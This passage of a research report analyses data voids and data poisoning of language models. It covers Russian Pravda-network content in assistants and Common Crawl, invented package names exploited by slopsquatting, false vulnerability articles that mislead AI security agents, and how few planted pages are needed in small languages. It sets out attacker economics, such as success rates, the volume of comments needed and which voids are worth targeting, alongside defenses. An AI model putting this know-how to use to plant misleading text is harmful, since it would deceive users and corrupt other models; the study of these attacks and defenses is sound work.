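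It remains unclear how much the Pravda network adds to the sources it copies. By May 2025, according to Sadeghi, some assistants had stopped linking to its sites but still repeated false Russian claims, now citing other propaganda outlets. If blocking the network only leads assistants to use another copy of the same story, the network itself may add little, even though the story still does harm. A better test would be to ask the same assistant the same questions with and without the network's pages in its search results.

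Neither audit shows how often users receive such answers, because the testers chose questions about stories they already knew to be false. Alyukov and colleagues argue that people rarely ask anything so specific. That may be true of questions about laboratories in Armenia, but users can see a rumour like the one about Truth Social on social media and then ask about it.

### Russian sources on well-covered subjects

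Maristany de las Casas (2025) put much broader questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in *Talking points*, a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation. The questions covered peace talks, NATO, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes, and were asked in five widely spoken European languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited Russian state media or other sources tied to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion.

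The study found only two links to the Pravda network. This agrees with the second audit, in which questions about well-known claims never led to the network. But other Russian sources did appear in the answers, even though people have written a vast amount about the war in Ukraine. Established outlets like RT can presumably compete in search results in a way that the network's unknown sites cannot.

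Maristany de las Casas suggested that data voids may explain why answers on some topics cited more Russian sources than others. Nearly a quarter of answers about Ukrainian military recruitment cited them, while answers about refugees cited the fewest. However, he did not measure how much other text existed on each topic. He also counted citations rather than false statements, so his 18% isn't comparable with NewsGuard's 33%. He concluded that the available data could not show whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

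One of his examples shows why blocking a publisher's own site may not be enough. When asked questions in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an English RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

In December 2025, NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* reported that the ten leading assistants, given 30 prompts about Russian false claims, repeated the claims 20% of the time, down from 33% in the earlier test. The drop doesn't show that the assistants had improved, because NewsGuard doesn't say whether it used the same claims or the same mix of prompts.

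NewsGuard also tested a model with two of its own commercial products added, and it repeated none of the claims. One product kept out unreliable publishers, while the other supplied a debunk whenever a question matched a known false claim. Since NewsGuard added both at once, the test can't show whether removing the false pages or supplying competing text made the difference. The test also used claims NewsGuard had already catalogued, and NewsGuard would have no debunk for claims in a void nobody has noticed.

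At the same event, NewsGuard's other co-chief executive, Steven Brill, said that the network had published about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. Dividing 3.6 million articles by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified gives a similar number, about 17,400. If his figure comes from that division, it counts every article as repeating one of those claims. The American Sunlight Project looked at 100 articles that the American site published on 30 January 2025, and 20 of them were about an air accident in Washington the day before.

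When a language model answers from search results, even 18,000 pages on one claim have little effect if a few articles from established news organisations fill the top results. The number of pages could matter much more when the text is used for training.

### The network in Common Crawl

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) has measured how much of the network's text reached Common Crawl. According to its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

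A monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so all 40,000 archived articles would make up 0.002% of one crawl. The experiments with trigger strings showed that a tiny share can be enough, and the number of pages about a particular claim is more informative. If every archived article repeated one of the 207 false claims, there would be fewer than 200 articles per claim on average. Many articles are about other things, and duplicate removal and corpus filters would reduce the number further. However, a few claims may have far more pages than average, and the count leaves out the network's sites in other languages.

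DFRLab thinks this material will almost certainly skew future models, but it could not test that with the model it used, the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has no instruction training. The model's training text ends in December 2023, and the network published nearly all of its articles after that.

It could test older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. This is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model would assert the story in reply to an ordinary question.

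The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed them. The model may also have trained on them without memorising the wording, since models mostly reproduce text they have encountered many times. In that case, it could still have absorbed some of the claims.

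Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Their websites load articles with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites were in plain HTML, and the model could reproduce some of them.

The network's claims may also reach training data through other people's writing. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources. Many developers train on Wikipedia, and they would still collect the sentences those contributors wrote even if they blocked every Pravda site.

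## Obscure technical terms: whether existing voids can be found

The Pravda network publishes so much that it fills some data voids without anyone choosing them. An attacker with only a few pages has to choose a void, and can either make a new one or look for an existing one. Making one takes no effort. Mannino and colleagues give the example of "battery equator jargon apple", a search that returns hardly anything relevant and that nobody has a reason to type. In 2016 the words "satan pizza hillary children" looked just as random, but people who searched for them found pages about Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that linked Hillary Clinton to a child sex ring in a pizza restaurant.

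A made-up term needs somebody to promote it. In an example from Guerra and colleagues, someone praises an imaginary supplement, "Ulvexa", on a forum for parents and urges others to look it up. A parent who then asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe may well get the attacker's page, but one who asks which supplements are safe for children probably won't. The attacker has to reach most askers some other way first, which removes much of the benefit of having an assistant repeat the claim.

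An existing void is more useful to an attacker than a new one because people already ask about it. It is also harder to identify, because the attacker has to know both that other text is missing and that people are asking. Such voids seldom last, since a question that many people ask usually attracts someone who wants to answer it.

### Package names that models invent

The best measurements come from software. Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in a public registry such as PyPI (for the language Python) or npm (for JavaScript). A programmer can install a package with one command that includes its name. Language models that write code sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register that name and upload malicious code, which runs on the computer of the next programmer who installs the package the model named.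 Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

An invented package name is an unusual data void because programmers look for it only after a model has suggested it. The attack also doesn't work through training or retrieval, since the malicious package doesn't change what the model writes. Package names can therefore show whether someone can find voids that people encounter, but not how planted text affects a model.

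Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the coding questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers checked the package names in the answers against lists of everything in the two languages' package registries. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that didn't exist, under 205,474 different names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All the models tested on Python invented names more often when a question concerned something that had become popular in the past year, as would be expected if they had trained on less text about it.

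Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's model, the only open one, was no worse than the others. Many smaller open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for eight models writing Python.

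### Why recurring names are predictable

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model will produce it again for somebody else. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues picked 500 questions that had led to an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% where it came back all ten times. It never came back in 39%, which leaves about 3% where it came back exactly once.

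This split between "always" and "never" shows that the invented names are not all random errors. If every name had an even chance of recurring in each answer, only about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would have appeared in all ten. The names that kept recurring must be among the model's most probable continuations, which also explains why restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't reduce the number of invented names.

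The names would be hard to guess without a model, since only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two letters of a real package's name and nearly half differed by six or more. But anyone can easily find them by asking a model questions and checking the names in its answers against the registry. This is also inexpensive. Churilov's whole study, with almost 200,000 answers, cost about $1,160 in fees to the models' developers.

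### Names that several models share

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented package names were each produced by only one of the models tested. An attacker who registered a package under such a name would threaten only that model's users. This is evidence against the idea that one campaign could mislead many models at once.

In Churilov's study, all five models invented the same 104 names. These were only 4.6% of the 2,282 names he found, but they made up about 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). On average, a shared name appeared 26 times and any other name fewer than twice. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a name that comes up often has more chances to turn up in all five models. An attacker would still prefer the frequent names, which are also the most likely to work across developers.

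Churilov also compared the models in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of names both models invented divided by the number at least one of them invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of 1,005 names, or 0.34, while the average pair scored 0.22. The two Claude models scored only 0.18, although the same company made both. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports more similarity between two of Meta's Llama models. The larger model found a real package in only 14 of the 85 cases where the smaller one had failed to, and it often invented the same names. These were adversarial questions, however, so the overlap may be lower in ordinary use.

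Shared names have two likely causes. Tutorials across the web may refer to a package by an informal name, which then ends up in every developer's training data. Or the models may all apply the same naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. Churilov couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but only the first involves a shared source. He found that 54 of the 104 shared names were one letter away from a real package's name, so attackers could guess shared names more easily than most of the names Spracklen and colleagues collected.

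### Few people register the names

Attackers seem to have filled few of these voids, even though they are easy to find. By November 2026, about six months after Churilov's tests, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%. At least one of the packages contained malware. Most of the others may be harmless. Churilov did not inspect their contents, and researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers away. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

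An accident let Churilov test whether publicity leads to registrations. He had sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, but the next day it ended up in a public folder, where it stayed for six months. In that time, one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones gained packages, about 1% of each group. But the main comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%, and few people may have seen the list.

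The registries can close this kind of void completely by refusing a name. PyPI told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list open to outsiders. On npm, four of the 16 shared names are in a section owned by one organisation, so nobody else can use them. A search engine can't do the same, because blocking a term would also block honest pages about it.

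Developers can also make their models invent fewer package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that giving models information about real packages before they answer cut the average rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues reduced one DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by fine-tuning it on answers with real packages, but the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method that aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model's output as it writes. The simplest remedy is to check that a package exists, but this fails once an attacker has registered the invented name.

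### False write-ups about new vulnerabilities

Newly discovered security holes create another kind of void that real users ask about. As soon as a software company announces one, security staff want to know how it works, but almost nobody has written about it yet. An attacker doesn't need to search for this void because the announcement reveals it.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested how false technical articles affect AI security agents, which are language models that use software tools to look for weaknesses in programs and consult articles by specialists. The researchers built an agent with a private collection of 8,651 articles and wrote false ones for it, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. They counted a false article as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in that article, a stricter test than whether the agent repeated the claim.

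Three of the 11 real vulnerabilities they used were well known, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java component. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three. The other eight had become public after the model's training data ended, and the agent believed the false claims about seven of them. Those claims described supposed protections, such as a safeguard in Microsoft's SharePoint. An agent misled this way may dismiss a real vulnerability as harmless or waste effort on an attack that can't work.

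The exception was a flaw in the database program Redis. An earlier Claude model had accepted the false article, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited details of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. So a model can reject a false claim about a new vulnerability if it has enough general knowledge of the software.

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what evidence agents can use against a claim. Agents nearly always reject claims they can check against program code in front of them. If the code doesn't settle a claim, the outcome depends on what the model learned in training. When a claim is about how software behaves while it runs, agents can check it neither in the code nor from memory, and they believed such claims every time.

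This explanation is partly circular, because Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to groups partly according to whether the agent had believed the claims. The contrast between famous and new vulnerabilities doesn't depend on that sorting. If the four rejections had fallen at random among the 11 cases, the chance that they would include all three famous ones is

(4/11) × (3/10) × (2/9) ≈ 0.024

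This would be an unusual coincidence, but the famous vulnerabilities were also older. Testing an old vulnerability that few people had written about would help separate the effect of coverage from the effect of age.

The same study offers some evidence on whether planted text works on models from different developers. The researchers used security puzzles from a mainly Korean-language site and gave the agent false articles with no correct ones alongside them. The false articles misled Claude in all five of its tests, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in all nine of theirs. But the researchers supplied the false article to each model, so the test doesn't show whether different search tools would have found it.

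Park and colleagues use the term "information monopoly" to mean that the planted article is the agent's only source of information. This is narrower than an evidence share of 1, because a planted page can be the only one on its subject and still fail if the agent can inspect the program itself. In one puzzle, the models believed a false article when the researchers gave it to them, but in a complete test Claude rejected the claim after also finding program code that contradicted it.

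Asking the agent to separate checkable claims from uncheckable ones reduced its belief in the false articles from 100% to zero or nearly zero in five puzzles, where it could use the program code as evidence instead. Without such evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but can't supply the right answer. Retrieving several articles also helped, but only when at least one of them was correct.

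### Looking for voids without a registry

A registry makes it easy to see that a package name is unused. For ordinary subjects, an attacker would have to establish that text is missing, and whether they can do so depends on the route of attack.

When an assistant retrieves text to answer a question, it may reveal a void by saying that it found nothing. Guerra and colleagues used ChatGPT this way to check their made-up claims. To look for voids in training data, anyone can download an open training set such as Dolma 3 and count how often a term occurs. Commercial developers may use other sources and filters, though, so a term missing from an open set could be common in theirs.

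The warnings on Google's results pages were a poor guide to where voids were. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* distinguishes warnings about irrelevant results from warnings about unreliable ones. About 98% of the warnings were about irrelevant results, and these appeared mostly on long queries, which may have been too specific to match any page. In October 2023, only 301 of the 1.4 million queries drew a warning about unreliable results. When the researchers repeated these queries about every four hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of those with a warning lost it from one round to the next. By September 2024, no query drew this warning, although the results had hardly improved.

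The researchers then trained a classifier on Google's warnings, and it flagged 29 to 58 times as many queries as Google had. So an outsider can find far more voids than a search engine flags. But the classifier looks for unreliable pages as well as missing ones, and a search that already returns several conspiracy sites is less empty than it appears. The queries also came from posts in which people told others to search for something, so in many cases somebody may already have been using the void.

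Demand for a term is harder to measure than a lack of text about it. Search companies know how many people look up each term. Public tools give outsiders rough estimates for popular terms but may omit those with very few searches. The questions people ask an assistant are mostly visible only to its developer.

### Voids that fill before the planted text works

Even a correct estimate can go out of date. Only about 36% of the pages that Google returned in October 2023 still appeared for the same query the following March. An attacker who targets retrieval can check the results again and adjust. An attacker who targets training needs the void to stay open until the developer collects the text, and people must still be asking about the subject when the new model comes out, perhaps months later. A new vulnerability is a poor target for training because the product's manufacturer and other specialists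 will usually have explained it by then. An old, obscure subject is a better target if people ask about it.

Attention can close a void, as happened with Nellie Ohr. She was little known until mid-2017, when a conspiracy theory connected her to the investigation of Donald Trump's ties to Russia. Her husband, who worked at the US Justice Department, had a part in the investigation. Supporters of the theory spread her name on Reddit and Twitter, and people who searched for it found mostly their version.

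Mannino and colleagues reconstructed how the search results changed by limiting Google searches to successive dates. They scored each side by adding up 1/rank for its pages among the top 50 results, so a few pages at the top can outweigh many further down. For example, a side with the first two results gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, slightly more than a side with all of the next eight (about 1.43). At first only the conspiracy theorists scored above zero. The debunking pages reached their highest score when major newspapers began covering the theory, and the contest took two years to settle.

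The researchers also simulated such contests as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator", who each add one item per turn from a fixed supply. Wikipedia pages stood in for the web. In a second version, the players added facts to a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "Obama – born in – US" that search engines use for direct answers. In this version, a void is a missing link, and each player adds facts that make their own answer look more probable. In the early stages, mitigators who published their most influential items first did better 95% of the time than those who chose at random.

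Defenders can publish quickly only if they know about the void. Mannino and colleagues assume that defenders know the exact search terms, because rumours often circulate in closed groups before they spread. Defenders are less likely to know them when the void is a niche technical term, because no rumour draws attention to the planted page. They also have to decide which of many quiet voids are worth filling, and they have the same trouble estimating demand as the attacker.

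### What a void is worth

A simple estimate of a void's value is the number of people who ask about it multiplied by the chance that planted text reaches the answer. The table compares a made-up term that an attacker has to promote with an existing niche term. All the inputs are assumed, although a chance of one in three is close to what Guerra and colleagues measured for new terms.

| | Made-up term | Existing niche term |
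|---|---|---|
| People who ask in a year (assumed) | 60 | 2,000 |
| Chance that planted text reaches the answer (assumed) | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Answers affected | 20 | 400 |

In this example, planted text about the niche term reaches 20 times as many answers, even though some competing text lowers the chance of success. If filling either void takes the same effort, an attacker could pick the wrong niche term 19 times out of 20 and still do as well as with made-up terms. But the advantage depends heavily on how many people ask about the niche term. If only 200 people ask, and accurate pages fill the void after six months, planted text reaches about 20 answers, the same as for the made-up term.

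Invented package names are the one case where a similar estimate can use some measured numbers. In Churilov's tests, an average shared name appeared about once in every 7,700 answers. If programmers asked these models a million similar questions a day (another assumed number), such a name would come up about 130 times a day. Some of the programmers who saw it would probably install the package, but it is unclear how many. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which programmers downloaded a package published under an invented name, and some built it into other software.

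## Small languages: where a little text is a large share

An attacker can easily find data voids in some languages. A subject with thousands of good pages in English may have a handful in Somali and none in Greenlandic, so many ordinary questions in those languages fall into data voids. Here, a small language is one with little text on the web, and the number of people who speak it is a poor guide to how much there is.

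*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) is a free training set of non-English text built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. It has about 3 million documents in Icelandic, which has well under a million speakers, but only about 430,000 in Amharic, which is spoken mostly in Ethiopia. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) puts the number of Amharic speakers at 57 million.

### The same pages in two languages

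Suppose an attacker publishes two million words, or 4,000 pages of 500 words each. In a language with 20 billion words of other web text, roughly the amount of Finnish in FineWeb2, the planted text makes up

2 million/(20 billion + 2 million) ≈ 0.01%

of the total. In a language with 20 million words, it makes up

2 million/(20 million + 2 million) ≈ 9%

These are shares of all the text in each language, not evidence shares. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is about a particular vaccine. The larger language then has 4,000 pages about it and the smaller one has four. If 250 of the planted pages are about the vaccine, their evidence share is 250/4,250, or about 0.06, in the larger language and 250/254, or about 0.98, in the smaller one. The attacker would need about 250,000 pages to reach 0.98 in the larger language.

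A small language helps the attacker only if the evidence share matters. In a model trained on many languages, 250 planted pages are the same fraction of the whole training set whichever language they are in. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a trigger string barely changed with the amount of other text, so a small language probably wouldn't make that kind of attack easier. But it could make a false claim easier to plant, if accurate pages in the same language would otherwise counteract it.

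### Bibles, encyclopedias and the wrong language

FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of a language and a script. Only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In about 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and Bible sites account for most of these.

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection covering nearly 200 combinations of language and script. In up to 25 of them, many involving African languages, more than half the documents come from biblical sites. The proportion is presumably lower than in FineWeb2 because the collection leaves out most of the smallest languages.

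A Bible translation contains nothing about vaccines or this year's election, so a small language may have even less competing text on such subjects than you would expect from its total word count.

The software that sorts pages by language may exaggerate the Bible's share. Penedo and colleagues point out that Bible translations are often the only clean text available for training a classifier to recognise a language. A classifier trained on them might recognise scripture more reliably than a news story or a forum post. If so, it would miss some planted text as well as some accurate text.

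Classifiers also assign pages to the wrong language, especially when a small language resembles a much larger one. To reduce these errors, Penedo and colleagues compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others, then removed most documents that contained no words from the relevant list. Native speakers of three languages each checked 2,000 documents to measure the improvement.

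| Language | In the right language before filtering | In the right language after filtering | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |

FineWeb2 lists 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic. If only 4.1% of that is genuine, the real amount is about 35 million words, close to the size of the smaller language in the example. Two million planted words would then be about 5% of the Moroccan Arabic instead of 0.2%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only about 35 genuine documents. The mislabelled pages may also still compete with the planted text, since most of them are presumably in other kinds of Arabic.

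Speakers who checked samples for Oepen and colleagues found similar errors. They estimated that 66–75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, which Bosnian speakers can read easily. The rate was 19–31% for Asturian, which is often confused with Spanish, but 4–11% for Yoruba, a West African language.

Somali has about 25 million speakers, slightly more than Dutch, but little Somali text may remain after cleaning. Dahir combined three existing sources of Somali text, with about 588 million words in total. After he removed duplicates, very short pages and text that looked unlike normal Somali, about 303 million were left. FineWeb2 has nearly 250 times as many words of Dutch. The largest Somali source was an earlier version of the HPLT collection. Its makers had already cleaned it, yet 17.3% of its Somali documents were exact copies of others.

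The Somali Wikipedia contributed only about 2.5 million words, not much more than the attacker publishes in the example, but it influenced which other pages Dahir kept. He took 2,221 of its longer articles as a model of good Somali, measured how many of each page's five-character sequences also occurred in them, and dropped the 15% of pages that matched least. Penedo and colleagues also used each language's Wikipedia to set some of their filters. Some editions contained so much English that English words appeared on the lists of those languages' most common words. People who write a small Wikipedia can therefore affect a training set through the filters as well as through their own text.

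### Wikipedias that hardly any speakers write

In 2020, it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. Much of his text was English with altered spellings.

The Greenlandic edition had a similar problem. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two of them contributed to the site over two decades. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, people who didn't know the language had filled much of the site with machine translations containing grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't speak it.

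Machine translation has also filled larger parts of Wikipedia. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40–60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages.

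Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in a language, so translation software picks up the mistakes in its articles. People then use that software to write more articles, which can repeat the mistakes.

These articles show that a few people can supply much of a language's text, and that bad pages can survive for a long time when hardly any speakers are checking them. But the articles are not planted text, and it is less clear how much they changed any model's answers. A speaker would also notice their garbled grammar at once, but might believe a false claim in fluent prose.

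DFRLab found 28 Wikipedia links to Pravda network sites in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, two minority languages of Russia, which may be connected to a deliberate campaign. DFRLab took this as a sign that the network was also targeting people inside Russia. But the numbers are small, and an editor may have added a link simply because the site looked like ordinary local news.

### Weak answers and planted answers

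Language models often do worse in small languages even when nobody has planted anything. Badhe and colleagues describe severe drops in performance in Amharic and in Sepedi, a South African language. They blame both the lack of text and the way models split words into tokens. Developers usually choose the splits to suit English, so words in other languages break into many small pieces that are harder to learn from. Dahir found that GPT-4's tokenizer split the same Somali sentences into about 1.7 times as many tokens as a tokenizer he had built from Somali text.

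Badhe and colleagues cite a finding by Shen and colleagues that models were more likely to produce harmful content and less likely to follow instructions in small languages.

Two audits found differences between languages, but neither tested planted text. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* reports that when seven models judged health claims in 21 languages, their accuracy varied by language. The claims were ones that regulators in Britain and the European Union had authorised, plus 9,088 public-health claims that journalists had checked.

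The second audit, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), found that Copilot's safeguards worked significantly better in English than in German or Dutch on questions about the 2024 elections. FineWeb2 contains 262 billion words of German and 75 billion of Dutch, so neither language is close to being a data void. A gap between languages can therefore come from how a developer builds and tests its safeguards, even when there is plenty of text. An audit that found more false answers in Somali than in English would not by itself show that planted text had caused them. It would also need to trace the answers to particular pages, as Guerra and colleagues did with invented names and studies.

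Journalists and researchers have tested chatbots on known disinformation in several languages, but mostly in languages with plenty of text. In January 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on ten false claims in seven languages, as DW reported. The chatbots confirmed the claims in just over a quarter of 2,100 answers. That rate was slightly lower than in NewsGuard's audit of Pravda claims, but the January audit used different claims, not all of them pro-Russian. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the chatbots did worse in some languages than in others.

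NORDIS, a Nordic group that studies disinformation, tested chatbots in Finnish, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites without warning users that the sites were Russian propaganda. The Dutch investigative programme Pointer tested eight chatbots in Dutch and found that they often repeated the Pravda network's claims, including that Ukraine had started the war. According to NL Times, Copilot and the chatbot from the French company Mistral repeated them most often.

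These results show that the network's material appears in answers in languages other than English. They provide little evidence about small languages, because FineWeb2 has at least 20 billion words in each of the five languages tested. The Dutch test was also separate from NewsGuard's English test, so differences between their results could come from the questions asked.

Chatbots may since have become better at handling propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". Asking them the same questions in Somali and Amharic would be useful.

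### Filters, borrowed knowledge and the number of users

Language filters may remove planted text in a small language before it reaches the model. FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2, keeps only documents that a classifier accepts as English, roughly 40% of those in Common Crawl. In the pipeline Graf and colleagues tested, the English filter removed about 60% of the pages that had passed the earlier rules.

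A multilingual filter can fail too. Dahir tested three language classifiers on 200 texts, 40 of them in Somali. He scored each classifier from 0 to 1, with a lower score if it missed Somali texts or labelled other texts as Somali. The best scored 0.88. The worst, a version of fastText that developers have used to build several large training sets, scored 0.14.

However, these filters discard accurate pages along with planted ones, and a developer that wants its assistant to answer well in Somali has a reason to keep Somali text. Filtering the training corpus also doesn't protect an assistant from planted text that it retrieves when answering a question.

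Knowledge from larger languages may give better protection. A model that has read thousands of English pages about a vaccine might use them to answer a question in Somali. A simple way to include this is to count each competing page in another language as a fraction k of a page in the small language. With p planted pages, c competing pages in the same language and d in other languages, the evidence share becomes

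s = p/(p + c + k × d)

The vaccine example has 250 planted pages (p), 4 other pages in the local language (c) and 4,000 pages in other languages (d). The planted share (s) is 0.98 if nothing carries over between languages (k = 0), 0.38 if each foreign page counts a tenth as much as a local one (k = 0.1), and 0.06 if it counts fully (k = 1). So even weak transfer between languages could remove much of the attacker's advantage.

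The true value of k is unknown and probably varies between subjects and models. Churina and colleagues found that false beliefs transferred only imperfectly across languages, so true ones might not transfer fully either. For a dispute in a Somali town that no foreign newspaper has covered, d is close to 0, so transfer would give hardly any protection. Local subjects in small languages are therefore probably the most exposed.

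Another objection is that an attack on a small language would reach few people. This is true of Greenlandic but much less so of Somali or Amharic, although many of their speakers may use an assistant in English or Arabic, or not at all. An attacker may also want to reach a particular small population, such as the voters of one region.

Graf and colleagues warn that planted text may saturate a small language more easily, but did not test this. None of the poisoning experiments described so far varied the planted share of a small language's text, so the claim that such languages are easier to poison is inferred from how little text they have.

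A controlled test could start with two copies of an open multilingual model and a subject that is well covered in English and Finnish but barely covered in Somali. Researchers would continue training one copy on 250 false documents in Somali and the other on the same documents in Finnish, each mixed with the text they would usually compete with in that language. They would then ask both models about the subject in all three languages. If the Somali documents changed the Somali answers more than the Finnish documents changed the Finnish ones, that would support the claim that planted text works best where little else is written. The English answers would show whether the false information had spread to another language.

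## Whether different developers would take in the same planted text

Planted text may get into one training set and miss another because developers choose their own crawls, extraction software and quality filters, as well as their own language filters. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment succeed, but they tested only Dolma 3's filters. They caution that other filters may give different rates and that large AI companies may not crawl the same pages as Common Crawl.

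### What the 0.13% depends on

At that rate, an attacker needs close to 190,000 attempts to get 250 planted documents into the training set. Nearly all of these attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, or 250/(0.719 × 0.055), based on the survival rates for text extraction and filtering. Roughly 23% of the pages with comments appeared to let people post without an account. Moderators and spam protection would stop some of the comments, but Graf and colleagues couldn't measure how many because they posted nothing on real websites.

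The filtering rate, 5.5%, combines three filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages, the English filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of what remained. A developer that dropped only the English filter would keep about 13.6% (0.288 × 0.471), if pages in other languages passed the quality filter at the same rate. Accepting every language could therefore make the success rate two and a half times as high.

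The wording of the comment mattered much less. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. The filters assess whole pages, and a 37-word comment is usually a small part of one. Whether a developer takes in a planted comment therefore depends mostly on how its filters assess the rest of the page.

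### The volume needed on a well-covered subject

Answers about well-known companies were harder to influence in Graf and colleagues' largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Without planted text, the model preferred the brand the attacker favoured in 52.5% of comparisons. When planted text made up 0.001% of its training tokens, that rose by 11.2 percentage points to 63.7%. After instruction training, the difference from a clean model was only 2.3 points.

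A hundred times as much planted text raised the first difference to 19.0 points and the second to 2.6. Differences of 2 or 3 points are hard to interpret, since the clean models of different sizes ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% after the same instruction training. On these well-covered subjects, little of the change in the pretrained model remained in the finished one.

Even this small effect took far more than 250 documents. The lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts to get that many comments into the training set. If the effect depends on the share of planted text rather than the amount, the number of comments needed grows with the training set. In FineWeb, which has about 15 trillion tokens, a 0.001% share would be about 3 million comments and take over 2 billion attempts.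 That is about the number of pages Common Crawl collects in a month, and a campaign of that size would be hard to hide.

### Training sets that borrow from each other

Common Crawl became one of the most important sources of training data after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, according to *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024). Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb all depend almost entirely on Common Crawl, so a page it misses will probably be missing from all three.

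Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive covers only a very small part of the web. Ostendorff (2026) explains in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that Common Crawl decides which sites to visit, and how many of their pages to collect, partly by how closely other sites link to them. A new site with few links from other sites may therefore reach none of the training sets built from Common Crawl, however many pages it has.

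The people who build open training sets also reuse each other's filters and data. The table lists some of these connections.

| Training set | Text extraction software | Taken from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Trafilatura | Quality rules from MassiveText |
| DCLM | Resiliparse | Rules from RefinedWeb |
| Nemotron-CC | jusText | Quality classifiers based on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM |
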